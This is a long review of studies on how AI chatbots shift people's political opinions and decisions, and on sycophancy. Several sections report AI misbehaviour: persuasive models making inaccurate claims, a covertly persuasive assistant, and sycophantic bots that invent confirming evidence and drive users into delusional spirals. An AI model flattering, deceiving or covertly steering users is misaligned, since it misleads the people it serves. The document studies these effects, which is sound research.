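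The AIs in these experiments were supposed to be respectful and factual, but Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the research, reports that AIs supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. It also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded or more willing to go along with it.

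### What remains after a month

A shift in opinion matters more to an election if it lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again after a month, and the results change how conversations compare with written messages.

| What participants received | Effect right away | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
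| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but almost all of that advantage had gone a month later. The decline in the advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.019), though the data can't rule out a remaining advantage of a point or two. The paper's main text emphasizes that the effects of conversation last and that conversation beats a fixed message. Both are true, but the extra persuasion from conversation seems to have been the part that faded. (The paper also puts the conversation's initial advantage at 41%, which would imply about 7 points for the message, but the direct estimate is 6.1.)

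In a second set of GPT-4o conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42% of the effect remained. Both estimates come from comparing the control group with the people who had the conversation, at each date.

Lin and colleagues used a different method when they contacted their American participants again. They predicted each person's change from the first answer to the follow-up using the change measured right after the conversation, adjusting for the first answer. They interpret the resulting coefficient as the share of the effect that persisted, so 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

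This method can find persistence when the conversation did nothing. Suppose nobody's opinion ever changes, but each answer contains some random error. Of two people who give the same first answer, the one with the higher second answer probably has the higher true opinion, and will therefore tend to give a higher third answer as well. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of r, the coefficient comes out at

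r / (1 + r).

At a correlation of 0.94, that is 0.48. The method would report that about half of a nonexistent effect had persisted.

Lin and colleagues checked their method with simulations, but the simulated answers before and right after the conversation contained no random error, so this problem couldn't appear. They chose the method because comparing the two groups at follow-up has less statistical power. In their simulations, that comparison detected a significant effect in 163 of 400 settings, and their method in 339. The extra power is of little use if some of it comes from random error. A larger follow-up sample would be a better solution.

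### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied such conversations in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10. Three-quarters of them then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while the rest chatted with a model about travel.

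The instructions encouraged people to explore their own views by discussing them with the chatbot. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the whole system prompt for these conversations was "Do not disclose your specific model name or company."

Without an assigned side, there is no obvious direction in which to count movement, so the researchers report absolute changes. Participants' ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on rules for AI chatbots, but random error alone can produce an average of about 0.75 on such a scale. Both averages were larger than in the travel group, so the discussions had some effect, but it must be well below 0.94 or 1.30 points.

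The researchers used deliberative polls to give the movement a direction. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed this method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue. A random sample of citizens answers a survey. They then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again.

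Four such polls, held between 2019 and 2023, had covered the same 65 proposals. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change after talking with an AI and the average change in the deliberative poll. The two sets of changes were correlated, both for US policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbot rules (p = 0.01). Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after AI conversations too. The six models had similar effects, though people enjoyed talking to some much more than others.

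The travel group showed no significant correlation, which the researchers take as evidence that discussing the topic was responsible. That is likely, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. If participants were split evenly across topics, about 255 people discussed each topic with an AI and about 85 discussed travel instead, so the travel group's averages had about 1.7 times as much random error, which alone could hide a correlation. A direct test of the difference between the two correlations would be more convincing. The 65 proposals are also probably not independent, because they belong to only 12 topics and opinions on solar, wind and hydroelectric power are likely to move together.

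Deliberation in the polls reduced the average distance between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while talking with an AI left it about the same (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, although the rise wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain these differences, since a chatbot is more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

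### Can deliberation separate good influence from bad?

Hewitt and colleagues propose judging whether an AI's influence is acceptable by whether it moves opinion in similar directions to deliberative polls. The main attraction of this standard is that people can accept it even if they disagree about whether support for a wealth tax ought to rise or fall, as long as they agree that informed discussion with people who disagree is a fair way to change one's mind. The researchers argue that a match is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign.

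The standard compares shifts in opinion, even though the case for deliberation rests on the process that produces them. Suppose informed discussion makes people more favorable to nuclear power. An AI that invents statistics about reactor safety could produce the same shift and score well. An AI that gave people accurate information missing from the briefing materials might move them the other way and score badly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts can have different causes and that an AI's influence might sometimes be better than a poll's. They suggest investigating large differences case by case and advise against training models to match the polls.

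The researchers also discuss practical limits. No choice of experts or briefing materials is completely neutral. The polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. All the data come from the United States, and the ideal of deliberation belongs to a Western liberal tradition that not everyone shares.

Another problem is that AI companies have a commercial interest in how people answer many of the questions. In the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, 36 of the 65 proposals concern AI chatbots, such as whether they should use people's past conversations without telling them. The comparison is most useful on these proposals, because a shift toward what suits the company and away from what deliberation produced would be a good reason to investigate further.

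Failing the standard seems to be a useful warning sign, but meeting it isn't enough to show that an AI's influence is good. The standard would not have caught the false claims that accompanied the most persuasive conversations in Britain. A reasonable assessment would also check whether what the AI told people was accurate and whether they knew it was arguing for a side.

### Influence through writing help

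An AI can influence people without debating them. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to suggest text favoring one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

The survey was essential because a post written with an AI's suggestions is partly the AI's text. Someone may accept a suggested sentence to save time without changing their mind. To get the person's stated opinion, researchers need to ask for it again after the person has stopped using the assistant.

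Writing help doesn't always have this effect. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase people's messages during online arguments. The suggestions improved the conversations, and both sides became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but policy positions didn't change. The results probably differ because the other assistant supplied opinions about social media, while this one helped people express opinions they already had.

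### Why smaller studies seem to find so little

Jiang and colleagues concluded from absolute change that people's opinions barely shifted. The table compares their experiment with the others by directed change, as a percentage of the scale.

| Experiment | Who was in it | Effect per AI, % of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Everyone | 9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People who disagreed with the AI at the start | 15 |
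| Jiang and colleagues, standard chatbot | People who disagreed with the AI at the start | About 15 |
| Frantzi and colleagues, AI argued "not far enough" | Someone who started at the midpoint | 10 |
| Frantzi and colleagues, AI argued "too far" | Someone who started at the midpoint | 4 |
| Lin and colleagues, psychedelics | People without a strong view | 11 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Supporters of both sides | 5 |
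| Lin and colleagues, US | Supporters of both sides | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues always assigned the AI the side opposite the participant's, so the right comparison is with the British participants who disagreed at the start. The two estimates are almost the same, although the one from the smaller experiment has an interval of roughly 5% to 25%.

Sample size explains a different disagreement. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and personalized messages were "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message." Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was about 3 points more persuasive than a fixed message, and that personalization added less than half a point. The Argyle study was smaller and could easily have missed differences of that size, so its result is weak evidence that none exist.

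The AI's instructions probably matter as well. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, while Jiang and colleagues allowed their AI to change its stance. An AI that concedes halfway through presumably persuades less, but nobody can tell how much less by comparing these two studies, because they also differ in country, topics and control group.

The size of the effect appears to depend most on the topic. The same research team, using much the same method, found an effect about eight times as large on opinions about psychedelics as on opinions about Harris and Trump. A single estimate of how persuasive AI is is therefore not very informative without a list of the topics tested.

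### From paid participants to daily life

Nearly all of these estimates come from people who were paid to discuss politics and had few distractions. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because long conversations full of information persuade best and it's unclear how many people would choose to have them. Their sample also wasn't representative of Britain, but weighting it by age, sex and education made little difference to the results.

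Some evidence suggests that people don't mind these conversations once they start, though researchers had to pay them to begin. Participants in Britain could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they continued for seven on average. In the American study by Hewitt and colleagues, 72% said they enjoyed the conversation.

The best field evidence comes from the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive AI assistant, which had about a tenth of the effect of a single survey conversation. This is a strong reason not to apply survey results directly to everyday use. But it doesn't justify cutting every survey estimate by 90%, because the assistant had to work its position into conversations about other things, while the survey chatbot could argue openly.

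The discount should be smaller for people who go to a chatbot for political advice. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, gave the subject at least as much attention as any paid participant and wanted help with choices he hadn't yet made. On the less familiar races and ballot questions, his situation was closer to the psychedelics experiment than to eight weeks of ordinary office tasks. But ChatGPT wasn't instructed to persuade him, so the larger effects from AIs instructed to persuade may still overstate its influence on him.

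## Testing whether an agreeable AI draws people together or apart

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which position the AI argued for. Ordinary chatbots tend to side with the user, so two neighbors who disagree about a new bypass can each get new reasons from the same chatbot to think they were right, and end up further apart.

To test this worry, researchers need people who lean in opposite directions and a comparison group that decides without AI. In a large experiment with both, the AI brought people closer together.

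### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. For example, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The researchers took all 30 decisions from an earlier study so they couldn't pick tasks that favored one result.

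Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount." The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with a baseline AI or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Both AIs had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes and began with a prewritten message that included the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message. After this stage, participants in all three groups made their final choice.

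The baseline AI was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the more sycophantic AI, this rose to 77%.

The main outcome is the gap between the average choice of people who leaned up (for example, toward sending more) and that of people who leaned down. It is measured in standard deviations of the control group's choices in each task.

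| Condition | Shift among people leaning up | Shift among people leaning down | Gap between them | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 1.03 | – |
| Baseline AI | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic AI | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The baseline AI closed about a fifth of the gap, even though most of its points favored the user's side. With extra sycophancy, the AI barely narrowed the gap but didn't widen it. The 95% interval for the last row runs from about −0.10 to +0.04, so any average divergence is probably small.

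Regression to the mean can't explain the narrowing, because the control group also stated a leaning before choosing. Extra thinking time probably can't either, since people had just as much time to chat with the more sycophantic AI and hardly converged. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, a question about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of divergence (p = 0.054).

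The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In three tasks, people chose between only two options, so someone almost sure to choose one could hardly move except toward the other, and random noise would look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty that an option was right, the overall estimate fell from 0.21 (in a version that adjusts for task and participant) to 0.13.

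The main result concerns people's choices, not their stated opinions. A person can take advice about how much to save without thinking differently about saving. The experiment's closest measure to a stated opinion was how confident participants were that the right answer lay above or below a set threshold. On that measure, the gap changed by only −0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.18). The baseline AI didn't detectably drive people's views apart, but the evidence that it brought them together is much weaker than it is for choices. Few of the tasks involved political party or identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on such subjects.

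### What researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the baseline AI to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected that it would widen the gap if it was. Only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the 0.13 that Conlon and Schwardmann found with the measure described in the survey.

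Survey respondents encountered the subject of sycophancy before making this forecast, which may have encouraged them to predict harm. Even so, most of those who predicted the right direction seem to have done so for the wrong reason. Nearly three-quarters of them expected sycophancy to backfire, so that a more flattering AI would make people converge more, but in the experiment it made them converge less.

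The baseline AI resembles the products people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline AI, and all were less sycophantic than the stronger version. The researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

These were first replies to strangers, however, and ChatGPT's political answers lean slightly further toward the user's party when memory is on.

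### Why slanted advice can still narrow a gap

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model of how biased advice can bring people together. Two users start with different guesses about the best answer. The AI has its own information, s, and adds a slant β toward the side each user favors, so one user hears s + β and the other hears s − β.

Each user subtracts the slant they expect, b, and averages the result with their own guess, much as people do in standard opinion-dynamics models. If w is the weight on the AI's advice and D is the initial difference between the users, the difference changes by

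w × [2(β − b) − D].

The AI's information cancels out of this formula because both users hear it. Suppose the users start at +1 and −1, the weight is 0.3, the true slant is 1, and the AI's information points to 0.

| Slant the users expect | How they interpret +1 and −1 | Where they end up | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.70 and −0.70 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.85 and −0.85 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
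| 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 2.0 | 0 |

In this example, even users who expect no slant keep their initial guesses, because the AI's advice is no more extreme than those guesses. The difference between users grows only if the slant they fail to notice is more than half the initial difference, so people who nearly agree are the easiest to drive apart. If these unsuspecting users had started only 0.5 apart, the difference would have grown by 0.3 × (2 − 0.5), or 0.45.

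The experiment's results imply that the more sycophantic AI came fairly close to this threshold. If users correctly allowed for the baseline AI's slant, its 21% reduction in the gap implies a weight of 0.21. With the same weight, the result for the more sycophantic AI implies an unnoticed slant of about 0.44 standard deviations, compared with the 0.51 at which the gap would begin to grow.

That calculation assumes the model is right, and the evidence for the model is indirect because nobody asked participants how much slant they expected. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (p = 0.02), as they would if they had learned from experience to discount flattery. But frequent users may also trust AI more, which would increase w and produce the same pattern.

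There is better evidence that the AI supplied useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting with the baseline AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the AI stated more facts, although the researchers didn't randomly assign how many facts it stated.

### Agreeable compared with what?

Other experiments have found that sycophantic AI makes people more extreme or more convinced they are right, but the results depend heavily on what the experiments compare it with.

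*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants talked about gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

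The validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the reverse. If people on both sides of an issue become more extreme, they also move further apart, so this supports the worry that AI instructed to be sycophantic drives people apart. But Conlon and Schwardmann, who discuss the same experiments, report that standard models without such instructions had no effect on political attitudes, so the two teams' results are closer than their titles suggest.

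In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them worst. This difference may explain why sycophancy didn't predict opinion change in the spoken conversations about feminism, where the judge looked for signs such as excessive praise.

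In a live experiment for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Half used a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable." The other half used one instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable."

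On a scale from 1 to 7, people who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The version of the study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people. According to the news site The Decoder, participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who used the critical AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the sycophantic AI.

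These differences are substantial, but the sycophantic AI may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical AI may have made them more apologetic. Without a group that used no AI, nobody can tell how much each effect contributed to the 1.03-point difference.

A critical AI can move people. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, compared people who defended their own view against an opposing chatbot with people who defended it in an essay. The chatbot group moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side, though the essay conditions had only 58 participants in total.

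A neutral AI makes a fairer comparison than a critical one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI, using a second step to remove validating language from its replies. In an additional test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that the critical AI may have produced much of the difference they found.

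Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than those who used a challenging AI, but not detectably more than those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users also became slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). This could eventually affect disagreement between people, because friends and relatives are a main source of the objections that an agreeable chatbot leaves out. However, participants spent no less time with others during the study.

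The AI's apparent identity can matter too. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other, on scales from 0 to 100.

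| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap, compared with an agreeing chatbot from one's own party |
|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 |

The last result disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. The first result shows that agreement can reduce hostility when it seems to come from an opponent. When the chatbot from people's own party disagreed with them, the gap shrank mostly because they felt colder toward that party, which is a less appealing way to reduce polarization. Most of the effects were gone after a month.

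People's own positions didn't change detectably in any of these conditions. This is weak evidence that an agreeing chatbot doesn't change positions, because participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own view, and most probably started near the top of the scale, with little room to become more extreme. Kim and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether any version reduced hostility compared with no conversation.

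The choice of comparison also explains why studies seem to disagree about whether people want more flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful than the baseline AI, but the baseline was already sycophantic, so people may like agreement only up to a point.

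### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

Average results can obscure rare but severe harm. Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery or lived in a false universe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined logs of such conversations and found that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

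*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simulation that careful thinking isn't enough to prevent delusional spiraling. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about her source.

The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation it is false, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

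1. She states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. At 70% confidence in the claim, she endorses it 70% of the time.
2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
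4. She updates her belief as if the bot were impartial.

A piece of evidence for the claim would be 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Each confirming message therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each message against the claim divides them by 1.5. After n more confirming messages than opposing ones, her odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1.

| Net confirmations | Belief in the false claim |
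|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 11 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations take her past 99% confidence, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. With an impartial bot, the chance of ever getting 12 ahead in the wrong direction is only (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

A sycophantic bot creates a feedback loop. If a user happens to voice the false claim twice and the bot confirms it both times, her confidence in it reaches 69%. She is then more likely to voice it again and have it confirmed again. With a bot that is always sycophantic, half of users end up certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood, depending largely on what they said first. Two people with identical starting beliefs can therefore end up at opposite extremes, although the bot never tried to persuade either of them.

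Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. A bot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented evidence the user wanted to hear, so agreeing with the user caused more spirals than false information alone.

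### A truthful bot and a warned user

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first was to stop the bot from inventing evidence. A truthful but sycophantic bot can still choose which of its two true facts to report. Only 40% of the facts support the false claim, but a user who endorses it hears support for it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), because the bot reports a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two supports the claim.

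This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. By the same arithmetic, if a bot always selects facts this way, its next message is more likely to favor the false claim than the truth only when the user's belief in that claim is above about 71%. About 15% of users would eventually become more than 99% sure of the false claim, roughly 20 times as many as with an impartial bot.

The other remedy was to warn the user. She knew exactly how sycophantic bots behave but not how sycophantic this one was, and she estimated that from its replies while learning about the claim. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial bot. Above 50%, she quickly noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the bot.

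If a warned user's assumptions about bots are right, at most one in a hundred of the beliefs she holds with 99% confidence should be false. If she starts from even odds, her chance of ever becoming that sure of a falsehood is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Among a billion chatbot users, that could still mean up to 10 million people.

Combining the remedies, a truthful bot and a warned user, unexpectedly caused more spirals than pairing the warned user with a bot that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy to detect. Real users may do worse than the simulated one. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

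A later model makes mild sycophancy less dangerous. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, assume that a belief drifts back toward its usual level when nothing reinforces it. In the version where the user has no prior tilt, the logarithm of the user's odds, x, changes at the rate

a·x − 2r·sinh(x).

Here r is how strongly the belief drifts back, and a is the strength of the feedback, which combines the AI's echoing with the user's taste for flattery. For small x, sinh(x) is close to x, so a slight tilt fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above 2r. With r at 0.5, the threshold is 1. The belief settles at about 83% when a is 1.5, and at about 90% when a is 2. In this model, strong enough outside evidence can still push the belief back across to the truth.

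Neither team fitted its model to records of real users. Nobody has measured whether people forget a chatbot's encouragement quickly enough for Ghosh and colleagues' threshold to protect them.

### Why the models disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann's model predicts that people converge on average, while in Chandra and colleagues' model identical people can end up at opposite extremes. Both models assume sycophantic AI and rational users, so the difference must come from their other assumptions.

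One difference is the number of rounds. Conlon and Schwardmann model a single piece of advice, and their participants' conversations contained only four or five messages from the AI. Even if every message had been a confirmation of the kind Chandra and colleagues assume, five would raise a person's confidence only from 50% to 88%. The experiment was too short to produce the 12 net confirmations needed for a catastrophic spiral.

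More rounds alone wouldn't make the models agree, however. If Conlon and Schwardmann's users kept returning for fresh advice with the same slant, the difference between them would settle at twice the slant they failed to notice rather than keep growing, because the slant stays fixed as users become more confident. In the other model, growing confidence changes what users say, which changes the evidence they get.

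The models also differ in how informative the AI is. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every reply contains real information that both users share, which brings their opinions closer together. An always-sycophantic bot that invents evidence only restates the user's own opinion as if it were new information. A question about tax brackets is closer to the first case, and a question about whether the user has a cosmic mission is closer to the second.

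What users know about the AI also matters. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users know the average slant and correct for it, while the naive users in Chandra and colleagues' model don't know that slant exists. Warning the naive users brings the two models much closer together, although some risk of spiraling remains.

An experiment could vary all three assumptions. Researchers would recruit people who lean in opposite directions on one question and randomly assign them to a single session or 12 sessions about it. They would also vary whether the AI can consult reliable sources or has to work only from what the user says, and whether users get a warning about sycophancy. A further group would use no AI. The models make different predictions for several of these conditions:

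| Condition | Conlon and Schwardmann's model | Chandra and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| One session, informed AI | The gap narrows unless the unnoticed slant is large | Beliefs move, but almost nobody becomes certain |
| 12 sessions, informed AI, no warning | The gap settles at twice the unnoticed slant | Many people learn the truth, while others become certain of the falsehood |
| 12 sessions, informed AI, warning | The gap shrinks further | Spirals become rare but don't disappear |
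| 12 sessions, AI with no information | Little change if users know it has none | Unwarned users split toward opposite extremes |

Before the first session, the researchers should ask participants how much they expect the AI to favor their side. This would give the direct measure of expected slant that Conlon and Schwardmann lacked. They should also include a harmless factual question with a little-known answer, because people can converge on a mistake as well as on the truth.

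The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that such an experiment is practical, since 84% of participants in the AI groups completed all 12 sessions. But the study couldn't test for spirals. People chose from a range of topics and the AI kept no memory between sessions, so confirmations about one question had little chance to accumulate.

The researchers would also need to count the people who become nearly certain of something false, as well as compare averages. If 1% of the people on each side moved two standard deviations outward, the average gap would grow by 0.04 standard deviations. That is about the most that Conlon and Schwardmann's interval allows for their more sycophantic AI, so their average result is compatible with rare spirals. Distinguishing a 3% spiral rate from a 1% rate with 90% power would take about 1,000 people per group.

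## Writing an opinion-dynamics model for one person and one AI

Ratings from before and after a ten-minute conversation show how far each side moved, but not whether the person and the AI would have ended up agreeing if they had kept talking. Predicting that requires a rule for how each exchange changes the two opinions. *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) defines such a model by its network of who influences whom, its starting opinions and its rule for updating them, which may apply to everyone at once or only to some people at a time. With one person and one AI, the network is a single link, so the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the update rule.

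The classical rules all describe people, and they make different predictions about whether two parties who keep talking will end up with the same opinion. Below, h is the person's stated opinion, m is the AI's stance on the same scale, h0 and m0 are their starting values, and an exchange is one message from each side.

### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's (1974) model, each member of a group gives a fixed weight to everyone's opinion, including their own, and adopts the weighted average. They all repeat this until the group reaches a consensus. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviews early models of this kind, in which two people who interact each move their opinion toward the other's by a constant fraction of the gap. These models always end in consensus unless the network splits into groups with no contact. This led the psychologist Robert Abelson to wonder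 in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that researchers observed.

For two parties, suppose that in each exchange the person closes a share a of the gap and the AI closes a share b:

new h = h + a(m − h)

new m = m + b(h − m)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap.

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.08, the gap loses 13% of its size in every exchange and gradually disappears. (If a + b is above 1, the two pass each other every time. Above 2, they fly apart.)

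Their meeting point comes from a quantity that never changes. In each exchange h rises by a times the gap and m falls by b times the gap, so b·h rises by exactly as much as a·m falls, and b·h + a·m stays the same. When both reach a common position c, this sum equals (a + b)c. Therefore

c = (b·h0 + a·m0)/(a + b).

If the person starts at 2 and the AI at 8, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, they meet at 4. The person covers a third of the distance because a is a third of a + b. Halving both weights would roughly double the length of the conversation without changing where they meet.

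If the AI never moves, b is 0 and c is m0, so the person ends up agreeing completely with the AI, however small a is. Under this model, someone who moves 9 points out of 100 in a nine-minute chat would move the rest of the way to the AI's opinion if the chat went on long enough.

The equations above update both sides at once, but people and chatbots take turns. If the person updates first and the AI responds to the new opinion, each round multiplies the gap by (1 − a)(1 − b), and the person eventually covers a/(a + b − ab) of the original distance. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the person covers 45%, compared with 32% if the AI updates first and 40% if both update together. With weights around 0.05, the order hardly matters.

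### Attachment to the starting opinion

Whatever gave people their first opinion usually doesn't disappear when they start talking. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, added this to the averaging rule, so that in every round a person's new opinion combines the opinions around them with the conditions that produced their first opinion. A group's opinions can then stop changing without everyone agreeing. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, by Hegselmann and Krause, reproduces an example in which four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 end at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

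For a person and an AI, the simplest version is

new h = (1 − s)h0 + s·m

new m = (1 − w)m0 + w·h

Here s is the person's susceptibility, the weight they give to the AI's stance rather than their own starting opinion. The mirroring weight w is the weight the AI gives to the person's opinion rather than its own starting stance.

Once the opinions have settled, each equation returns the value that went in. Writing h* and m* for the settled values and putting the second equation into the first gives

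h* = (1 − s)h0 + s(1 − w)m0 + sw·h*,

and solving for h* gives

h* = [(1 − s)h0 + s(1 − w)m0]/(1 − sw).

The same steps give m* = [(1 − w)m0 + w(1 − s)h0]/(1 − sw). Subtracting one from the other, the final gap is

(1 − s)(1 − w)/(1 − sw)

times the first gap. It is zero only if s or w equals 1, so a single party with no attachment to the starting position is enough to produce agreement.

An AI that never moves has w = 0. The person then moves s times the starting gap and stops. Friedkin and Johnsen also derive this case, which fits persuasion experiments in which the AI actually maintains its assigned side. Any mirroring reduces the effect on the person. With s at 0.25 and a starting gap of 6 points, a completely firm AI moves the person 1.5 points, while an AI with a mirroring weight of 0.8 moves them less than 0.4.

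*Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) uses a common modern reading of the model, in which each person has a private "innate" opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that does. In an experiment, h0 is actually the person's first stated opinion, which may differ from the private one. It's not obvious what an AI's innate opinion would be.

A person can change slowly without being attached to their starting opinion. In Friedkin and Johnsen's full model, people can also give weight to their own current opinion. This slows the change but leaves the formula for h* the same, with s now equal to the weight on the AI divided by the combined weight on the AI and the starting opinion. If the starting opinion has zero weight, the person eventually agrees with the AI, however slowly they change.

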